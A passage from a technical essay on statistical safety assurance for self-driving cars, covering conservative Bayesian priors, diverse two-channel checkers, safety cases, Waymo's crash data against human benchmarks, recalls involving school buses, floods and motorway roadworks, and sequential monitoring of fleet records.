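Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources for $\theta$. Engineers can verify a simple safety subsystem, run the whole car in simulation, and look at how often earlier systems with similar evidence turned out to be as safe as their makers believed.

The invented company's budget allows a total of 10 in 100,000 for the four ways its proof can fail. This total is the limit $p$, and the goal is ten times stricter, so the proof alone doesn't support the goal. If perception misses pedestrians as often as its allowance permits, the car could fail five times as often as the goal allows, even though every component met its target. To support the goal through the budget, the company would have to tighten every allowance tenfold. Testing the perception system alone would then take 600,000 recorded encounters instead of 60,000, so the shorter staged test would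 depend on this much longer one.

Simulation has a similar weakness. A million simulated encounters without a failure put the simulated rate below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, well within the goal. However, the 400 paired tests in the earlier example could not rule out that the simulator misses a real failure in as many as 0.75% of encounters. Inferring the real rate from the simulated one requires a judgement about the simulator, and $\theta$ can't be higher than the assessor's confidence in that judgement.

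*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of previous similar systems to support a claim about a new one. This sounds more objective, but there are few self-driving systems to count. If 29 comparable systems had all met the goal, the company could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems do, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. But someone would first have to confirm that each of the 29 fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 encounters. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, that takes about 3 billion miles of failure-free driving per system.

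An assessor may have good reasons for a high $\theta$, but these calculations show that a company could easily choose 90% just because it requires fewer test encounters. If the evidence supports 50%, the 8,300 encounters leave the assessor only 68% sure, and the smaller test was not justified. The company can also count the same evidence twice by using early staged tests to justify a high $\theta$ and then including those tests among the 8,300. The method makes the inference trustworthy, but someone still has to justify the chosen $\theta$, and Zhao and colleagues concede that finding grounds for sufficiently strong prior beliefs "requires investigation".

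### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

High confidence may be easier to defend for one small component than for the whole car. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way to use this. The work grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The second system is much simpler, hard-wired, and does not depend on software, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design contains no dangerous faults.

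Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". Perfect means only that it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails in one encounter, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if both are true. Assuming the worst, that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does,

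$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\times p_B .$$

Unlike the product for Mobileye's two sensing channels, this one doesn't require independent failures, because the second number is the probability that the simple channel contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. The simple channel either contains a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same in every encounter, easy or hard. If we know both probabilities, a failure of the complex channel in one encounter doesn't change the probability that the simple one has a fault.

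Suppose the invented company's learned planner would cause a serious collision in 1 in 1,000 encounters if nothing checked it, and there is a 5% chance that the checker is imperfect. The product is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times0.05=\frac{5}{100{,}000},$$

which is half of what the company permits. Showing that the planner alone fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, a tenth of the direct test.

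The 5% needs its own evidence, such as a precise specification, a machine-checked proof that the code satisfies it, and tests without a failure. A proof doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. The faulty controller, for example, passed its proof but wasn't perfect. A single failure in testing invalidates the claim, because a component with a known fault can't be perfect.

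The assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, the planner fails in 0.5 of every 1,000 encounters and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they understood it badly, the figures are 1.5 in 1,000 and 9%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 5%, but the average of the products is 7 in 100,000, higher than the 5 in 100,000 found by multiplying the averages. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues), a later paper by some of the same researchers, extends the method to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

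Littlewood and Rushby handle the link by setting aside a probability $C$ that something common to both channels defeats them together, which gives a limit of about

$$C+P_A\times P_B ,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for $C$ in a system whose channels share almost nothing. That would raise the invented total to 6 in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, on the grounds that some doubt about the basic requirements always remains. At the first of these limits, $C$ alone would use up everything the company permits.

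### When the planner and its checker share perception

Self-driving cars rarely meet the condition that the channels share almost nothing, because the checker usually uses the same perception system as the planner.

Suppose that 80 of the planner's 100 failures per 100,000 encounters happen because perception doesn't report the pedestrian. The checker sees the same empty road and approves the plan. Only the other 20 failures are bad plans based on a correct description, and only these can be multiplied by 5%:

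$$\frac{80}{100{,}000}+\frac{20}{100{,}000}\times0.05=\frac{81}{100{,}000}.$$

That is eight times the permitted total, and a perfect checker would only reduce it to 80. A larger safety margin in the checker wouldn't help either, because the checker has no pedestrian to keep a distance from.

Littlewood and Rushby list shared sensors among the causes that can make both channels fail. They mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings. Airbus uses differently designed software channels in its flight controls, but the filtering software had no such backup. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe the same problem for self-driving cars, which build their model of the world with machine learning.

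One response is to give the checker its own sensors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends analysing whether a learned sensor and the guard that checks it could fail together, for example because they rely on similar input data. It also considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guard. But a simple radar channel will miss some pedestrians, so the checker as a whole can no longer be perfect. The company then again has two imperfect channels whose errors may be correlated.

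The opposite response is to deliberately give the monitor the same inputs as the main system. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) discusses a proposal of this kind called model-centred assurance, whose supporters argue that the main system's perception will always be better equipped than a monitor's. This is reasonable if the alternative is a monitor with very poor perception, but it gives up the independence that the multiplication requires.

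*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that checks the sensors themselves and the plausibility of what perception reports. Earlier work by the same researchers combined an RSS check on the planner with a separate perception monitor based on an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space contain an object of any kind. The newer monitor could catch some of the 80 failures, but the work concentrates on detecting perception errors, so the car still needs a safe way to react to them.

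The multiplication is still useful for a smaller claim. Given a correct list of objects, the invented planner produces a dangerous plan in 20 of 100,000 encounters, and the checker lets through at most 5% of those plans, or 1 in 100,000 encounters. This equals the allowance in the company's budget for software that departs from the proved design. Testing that allowance directly takes 300,000 encounters without a failure, while testing the planner at 20 in 100,000 takes only 15,000. Perception still has a separate allowance and its own 60,000 recorded encounters. Waymo's AI-based checking layer would not qualify for this shortcut without further evidence, because it is hard to claim that a learned component is perfect.

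### After one failure

Suppose the car hits one of the staged pedestrians at a dangerous speed. With one failure in $n$ encounters, the chance of the result is proportional to $x(1-x)^{n-1}$. The least favourable prior now puts the assessor's 90% at the lowest failure probability the car could have, instead of at the goal. A nearly perfect car would almost never have failed, so the failure counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good.

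The assessor therefore has to state a floor, the lowest failure rate a car could have. If the invented company sets it at 1 in 100 million encounters, perhaps because tyres burst and brakes break, it needs about 99,600 encounters with only that one failure. Before the failure it needed 8,300, and the ordinary rule for a test that allows one failure requires 47,400. With a floor a hundred times lower, the number rises to about 145,600. If the floor is zero because the assessor thinks the car might be perfect, no number of further successes restores the 95%.

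Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in their setting. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles of driving to claim a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles. With a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the assessor needs 1.15 billion.

A high opinion of the car makes one failure so damaging because the assessor has said very little. A belief that the car is "90% likely to meet the goal" leaves open the possibility that good cars practically never fail, in which case a failure means the car is probably not a good one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) studies a related question, the chance that software will handle its next $m$ tasks. It shows that if the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges,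 a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance to zero. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. A company should therefore state such beliefs before testing, because an outsider will reasonably suspect that beliefs added after a failure were chosen to rescue the result.

After a failure, engineers will usually repair the fault and want to restart the count, which discards the failure along with all the earlier successes. Salako and Muhammad recall a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under a prior that treats every failure probability as equally plausible, software needs 4,602 tasks without a failure to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229. In one of their examples, Salako and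 Muhammad replaced that prior with the worst one that matches it on three ranges of failure probability, and the totals rose to 46,861 and 52,320.

In the invented example, a failure after 8,000 encounters, followed by a repair and a fresh test of 8,300, would bring the total to 16,300 encounters, compared with 99,600 if the failure stays in the record. The right number may lie between them if the engineers can show the repair removed the cause. But the collision also bears on $\theta$, because the evidence that made the company 90% sure didn't reveal this fault. The company would need to justify using the same 90% again for the repaired car.

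### New software and new cities

A company seldom tests the exact software it will deploy in the exact city where it will operate. Zhao and colleagues treat a change of software and a change of city the same way. Let A be the old version or city and B the new one, and let $\varphi$ be the assessor's confidence that B's failure rate is no higher than A's.

If $\varphi$ is 100%, every mile driven in A counts fully for B. With any doubt, the worst prior includes a case in which A is nearly perfect and B just misses the target. A's clean record cannot rule this case out, so only driving in B can. After 69 million miles without a death in A, the company needs the following distance in B to claim human-level safety there with 95% confidence:

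| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Additional miles without a death in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Solving their formula exactly gives 177 million miles for the last row. Either figure is well over twice what A needed, even though the assessor thinks B is probably the safer of the two. B needs more miles because the assessor's 90% confidence in the strict goal was about A, and for B the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A. The evidence from A still helps, since RAND's rule would require 275 million miles for B alone.

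More driving in A eventually weakens the case for B. An extremely long record without failures suggests that A is far better than the goal, and the better A is, the more room there is for B to be worse than A and above the limit. Once A looks almost perfect, "no worse than A" becomes a weak description of B, so the assessor should look for direct evidence about B rather than stop collecting data.

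In the invented pedestrian example, suppose the company retrains its software after finishing its 8,300 encounters. The same formula requires about 2,400 further encounters if the company is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, and about 21,900 if it is 80% sure. At one staged encounter every five minutes, testing each release would take about 200 hours in the first case and 1,800 in the second. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would have time for 200 hours of testing per release, but not 1,800.

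The case for 99% can draw on simulation, a library of old tests that the new version must pass, and limits on what retraining may change. A record of steady improvement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a falling failure rate over many versions doesn't mean that each version is better than the last. A method that extrapolates the trend won't reveal a bad update until the car fails unexpectedly early. Changing the learned planner can also make an unchanged checker less effective, because the new planner may make dangerous mistakes that the checker is worse at stopping.

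### What the failure record leaves out

All these calculations need a count of failures, and companies often record only that a failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how much the missing detail matters. Its example is a checker that repeatedly decides whether to allow the planner's proposal or intervene. The checker can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous proposal.

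As long as the checker never fails, an assessor who tracks each type of failure needs the same number of correct decisions as one who tracks only the total. After one failure, the numbers can differ enormously. In the most extreme reported comparison, the checker fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more to recover the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who knows only the total. An assessor who thinks a good checker might never make that type of mistake can't recover the confidence at all.

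An assessor can use the most pessimistic prior available and still be too optimistic, because the prior is pessimistic only about the information in the record. If the log doesn't distinguish needless interventions from dangerous actions that the checker allowed, a good checker has some chance of producing the recorded failure. But if the log shows that the checker allowed something dangerous, a sceptic can suppose that good checkers fail almost entirely by intervening needlessly, which makes the observed failure strong evidence that this checker is not a good one.

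The effect is smaller for looser claims. In the pedestrian example, the company might distinguish collisions in which the car never braked from those in which it braked too late. If the floor of 1 in 100 million is split evenly between the two types, the number of encounters needed after one failure rises from 99,600 to about 118,300. Counting every decision can still bring a fleet into the extreme range quickly. A checker that makes ten decisions a second reaches 900 billion in 25 million hours. At 25 mph, that is 625 million miles, about three times Waymo's driverless total.

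Such counts also exaggerate the evidence, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls, eventually to zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the checker is good, or that it has spent the whole time in easy conditions where successes come in long stretches.

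When old logs don't record the type of each failure, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every way the failures could divide between the two types, then use the lowest result. With two failures, there are three cases to check: both of the first type, both of the second, or one of each. For new logs, it is better to record the type of each failure along with the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data.

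Engineers can't determine from even a detailed log alone whether the checker was right to brake. They have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, as they do when a human takes over during a test. Salako and Muhammad don't include errors in that reconstruction in their model, and they haven't converted failures per decision into collisions per mile.

### Writing down the argument

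A safety case brings this evidence together. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes its basic parts as claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence can come from the design, the development process, earlier experience, tests or formal analysis.

A claim can also carry its "defeaters", which are specific reasons why it might be false even though the evidence is sound. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make these an explicit part of an approach they call Assurance 2.0. Salako and Muhammad suggest using conservative Bayesian results as numerical claims within such a case. For the invented pedestrian, part of the case might look like this:

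| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker stops the car for every pedestrian on its list, if the brakes and the pedestrian behave as assumed | Machine-checked proof | The model quietly excludes people who step out too close |
| Perception reports too late in at most 5 of 100,000 encounters | 60,000 recorded encounters | The recordings contain only pedestrians whom the same perception system noticed |
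| Dangerous plans get past the checker in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters | 15,000 tests of the planner, and 95% confidence that the checker is perfect | The specification of the checker is wrong |
| The whole car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters | 8,300 staged encounters, and 90% prior confidence in the stricter goal | The evidence for the 90% doesn't reach the stricter goal |
| The released software is no worse than the tested software | Simulation and repeated old tests | Retraining made perception worse for a kind of pedestrian the tests leave out |

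The second and fourth rows show why the list of doubts has to be specific. "The data may be unrepresentative" is true of every test and doesn't suggest a remedy. If the doubt is that the car's own perception system selected the recordings, the company can address it by recording with roadside cameras.

Some doubts need to be quantified. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proof contains a serious mistake, and that the car would then fail in 1 in 100 encounters. This adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability, which is the entire amount permitted. A company that lists this doubt but leaves it out of the sum has not dealt with it.

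*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* shows how the rows depend on one another. In its example of a learned sensor monitored by a guard, the top claim covers how the sensor, the guard and the function that brings the system to safety behave together. A separate claim is that the sensor and guard are different enough not to fail together. An assessor who rejects that claim has to reconsider the top one, even if the evidence for each part is good.

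Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Retraining shows one reason why an argument is also needed. After the company retrains its perception system, the proof in the first row still holds, but the company has to test the second row again and justify the 90% in the fourth row for the retrained system.

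## Comparing the claim with driving on public roads

A safety case predicts how often a car will fail, and driving after release shows whether the prediction was right. A large fleet also covers distances that no test programme could. The largest public record is on Waymo's safety data page. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo gives.

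| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

These figures count every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo stressed when it announced them in September 2026. Its previous release, in June (Waymo, 2026), covered 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week.

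### Three serious crashes

Three crashes is a small number to base a percentage on. The 95% Poisson confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes over this distance, or 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. If the benchmark of 58 is exact, that interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks it "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive before publication. If two crashes marked "unknown" later proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

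This record would meet the invented company's overall target of at most one serious collision per 10 million miles, since even the upper end of the interval is one per 31 million. But the company's limit for the pedestrian behind the van requires 300 million failure-free miles, and the record is shorter than that.

### What the human benchmark contains

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways, where its own cars have driven little. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. These weights can change as the service expands, so the percentage reduction in crashes can change even if the cars drive the same way. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco was 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in an earlier version of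 the page and is now 6.71.

Human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, which is equivalent to dividing the reported crashes by 0.68. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's comparisons for serious crashes and airbag deployments don't use this correction.

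A less obvious mistake is to compare crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record is like each driver's, because it counts the crashes its own vehicles have. American police reports for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look much worse than it is. Waymo uses crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

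The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Like RAND's average, it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars match the "careful and competent" driver of British law. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### The insurers' study

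The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, avoided the correction for unreported crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators of driverless and test vehicles had reported to the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. After removing incidents on private property, incidents under manual control and contacts too trivial to call crashes, they judged that 22% of the remaining 736 might have been reported under those conditions.

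Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers on the same types of road in the same cities (95% interval: 60% to 75%). More than half of Waymo's miles were driven in Phoenix, but not more than half of the human miles, so the mix of cities could have distorted the overall comparison. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the reduction only slightly, to about 67%.

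In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

For injury crashes, the two sources agree almost exactly on the reduction but on none of the rates behind it:

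| Vehicles in injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's data page | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction, all cities | 82% | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The insurers' researchers counted fewer injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, since they excluded minor complaints of pain and added no unreported human crashes. The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure averages the whole urban area while Waymo's gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive. An assessor who took the Waymo rate from one source and the human rate from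 the other could therefore get a very misleading answer. Still, both methods found a reduction despite their different assumptions, which is good evidence that it is real.

Even over 50 million miles, the study recorded too few crashes of some kinds to estimate their rates precisely. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second result is compatible with no difference, but it gives no sign that hard braking by the software makes such crashes more common than they are for human drivers. There was one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The rate of cyclist crashes was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

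### The critics

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may also be a real benefit. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off in them too, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is the same as its reduction in injuries.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other, unnamed critics, who argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing human fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers this fairly well on its data page. Emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, but these are only about a quarter of all crashes. In a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims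 were 90% lower than those for human drivers in recent models and 92% lower than those for all human drivers. The study hadn't completed peer review when Waymo described it.

Koopman also objects, according to Infobae, that dashboards of totals can work as public relations and play down corner cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The same article reports 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months of federal records. That count alone is a poor measure of danger, because operators have had to report even very slight contacts. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But Koopman is right about corner cases, because a total can look excellent even if the car mishandles every example of some rare situation.

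### Why 271 million miles don't pass RAND's test

RAND calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo's fleet would have reached in early July 2026. The fleet doesn't meet the requirement, partly because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but RAND's death rate for human drivers also includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so this one has to count. With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

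However, RAND's benchmark may be too demanding for this fleet, because it averages all American roads, including motorways, and counts each death once however many vehicles crashed. In the IIHS data for surface streets, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, which would mean six over Waymo's distance. If the fleet were as dangerous as those drivers, the probability of at most one fatal crash involvement would be 1.7%, and the probability of at most two would be 6%. A difference of one crash, or a different benchmark, could therefore change the conclusion. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

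A bigger problem is that Waymo's total mixes every software version, including those that recalls replaced. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers software from before a December 2023 release, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) software from before May 2024, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) software from before November 2024. Another update began on 16 June 2026. At the fleet's usual pace, the updated cars could have driven at most about 8 million of the 271 million miles by the end of that month. Even if they had no serious crash, the upper bound on their serious-crash rate would be about one per 3 million miles, higher than the human benchmark of one per 4.7 million.

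An assessor who counts only the new version's miles would need about 14 million without a serious crash to show that it beats the benchmark. This fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. A large operator can therefore recheck each version against average human driving fairly quickly, but only after putting it on the road. To count miles driven by earlier versions as well, the operator has to justify its confidence that the new version is no worse.

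### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and moved it off.

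Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September, traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and began installing a correction on 5 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the injury rate didn't reveal the problem. Extrapolating from near misses wouldn't have revealed it either, because a car that passes a bus when no child is in the road doesn't need to brake hard.

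Rerunning old school-bus tests on each release is the method most likely to have found this fault, provided the simulated bus stayed long enough for the car to change its decision. A simple checker with the rule "don't move while the stop arm is out" could also have blocked the manoeuvre if the perception system detected the arm.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the correction made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. The car first stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped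 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's claim about human drivers but doesn't make the car's behaviour acceptable.

No test of the driving software alone could have revealed the assistant's mistake. The assistant needs a share of the failure budget, just as perception and the brakes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks for help at 1 school bus in 10 and assistants answer 1 question in 100 wrongly. Those answers alone would send the car past 1 bus in 1,000. The company could measure the assistants' error rate cheaply by showing them recorded scenes, and 300 correct answers in a row would support a rate of at most 1 in 100 at 95% confidence.

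### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles and covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the fleet may have driven more than 200 million miles with this weakness.

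Perception worked correctly here, so tests of perception alone would have passed. A proof that the car keeps a safe distance from other road users wouldn't have applied, because no other road user was involved. Simulation of the whole car could easily have found the fault once somebody thought to include deep water on a fast road. Generated worlds such as Waymo's are well suited to simulating such scenes.

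As an interim remedy on the same day, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In the sum over situations, this reduces how often a car encounters such flooding but does not change its probability of failing when it does. The remedy is sensible, but it depends on accurate flood forecasts and maps.

### Closed motorway lanes

The failures in motorway roadworks came in clusters. One Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes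 a couple's account of a car speeding through one such zone with police behind it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the motorway. Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume motorway service on 25 June.

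The second cause resembles the school-bus fault. In both, two sensible rules conflicted and the software prioritised the wrong one. Tests that cover roadworks and motorway hazards separately can miss this kind of fault, so engineers have to design tests that combine them. Formal methods can help too, because engineers who stated both rules precisely would see the conflict and have to decide which rule takes precedence.

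The 13 events happened on only three days, which also violates the Poisson assumption of independence. The rate could be between about half and 1.7 times the estimate if they are counted as 13 independent failures, or between a fifth and almost three times the estimate if they are counted as three incidents. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a serious crash in one of these zones wouldn't have changed its headline percentages.

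### What other operators publish

Teoh and colleagues point out that other operators of driverless cars in the United States publish little or no mileage, and that no national rule requires them to. They counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, but couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Such shares can't show which company was safer, because a company whose cars are good at avoiding other people's mistakes will have a higher share of crashes that are its own fault.

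Waymo's good record is therefore not evidence of how safe its competitors are. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warned that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 incidents by hand, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly every description. The researchers want operators to report mileage every month by place and mode of operation, file one main record per crash, and use the same injury scale as police.

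### Checking the prediction by situation

An operator has far better data than the public and can check each number in its safety case against its fleet's records. The frequency of a situation is the easiest number to check. The invented company assumed that one pedestrian steps out from behind a van per 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should record about 400 encounters, give or take 20. If it records 480, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the permitted failure probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000.

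The company can also count the times an assumption was violated without causing harm. Engineers can check whether the brakes delivered the deceleration assumed in the proof during each hard stop, and whether any visible pedestrian walked faster than the planner allows for. Late detections are harder to count because the car may have no record that a detection was late. Engineers can trace the recording back from the moment the perception system reported a person to find when that person first came into view. This misses anyone the car never detected, so the company still needs some independent cameras.

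### Alarms that allow repeated looks

A company that checks its record every week with an ordinary 95% test will sooner or later get a false alarm. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoid this. Let $\lambda_0$ be the predicted failure rate, and let $c$ be the factor by which the rate would have to rise to cause serious concern. After $k$ failures in $m$ miles, the company calculates

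$$L=c^{\,k}\,e^{-(c-1)\lambda_0 m}.$$

Each failure multiplies $L$ by $c$, and each mile without one lowers $L$ slightly. As with the bets on new kinds of failure, the company can raise the alarm as soon as $L$ reaches 20. If failures are independent, this rule has at most a 1 in 20 chance of raising a false alarm.

For the invented target of one serious collision per 10 million miles, with $c=5$, the alarm goes off if collisions arrive this fast:

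| Serious collisions | Alarm if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 million miles |
| 3 | 4.6 million miles |
| 4 | 8.6 million miles |
| 5 | 12.6 million miles |

If the true rate is five times the target, the alarm goes off after about 9 million miles on average. The fleet covers that distance in just over two weeks, but four or five serious collisions will have happened by then. Those collisions are the main reason to monitor milder events as well. Suppose the company predicts that its cars will wrongly pass 1 stopped school bus in 1,000, and a new release raises this to 1 in 10. With $c=10$, two violations within about 180 encounters are enough to trigger an alarm, so the company would usually detect the change after a few dozen buses.

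Watching many situations at once brings back the risk of false alarms. If a company watches 100 situations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect up to five false alarms even if every prediction were right. Raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the evidence needed for each alarm, measured on a logarithmic scale, is then about two and a half times as large. The company needs to handle clusters such as the seven cars on 18 May separately, for example by counting each night's roadworks once.

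### Deciding beforehand what triggers a restriction

An alarm is useful only if it leads to action, and a company with paying passengers has an obvious reason to wait for more data. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the flood, but five weeks passed between the first known school-bus event and its decision to install a correction. It may have had good reasons for the difference. An outsider can judge that more easily if the company has published its rules beforehand. For the invented pedestrian, they might look like this:

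| What the fleet records | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The checker approves a plan that breaks a proved condition | Withdraws that software version the same day |
| Pedestrians step out 20% more often than predicted | Slows its cars beside parked vans until it has recalculated the limit |
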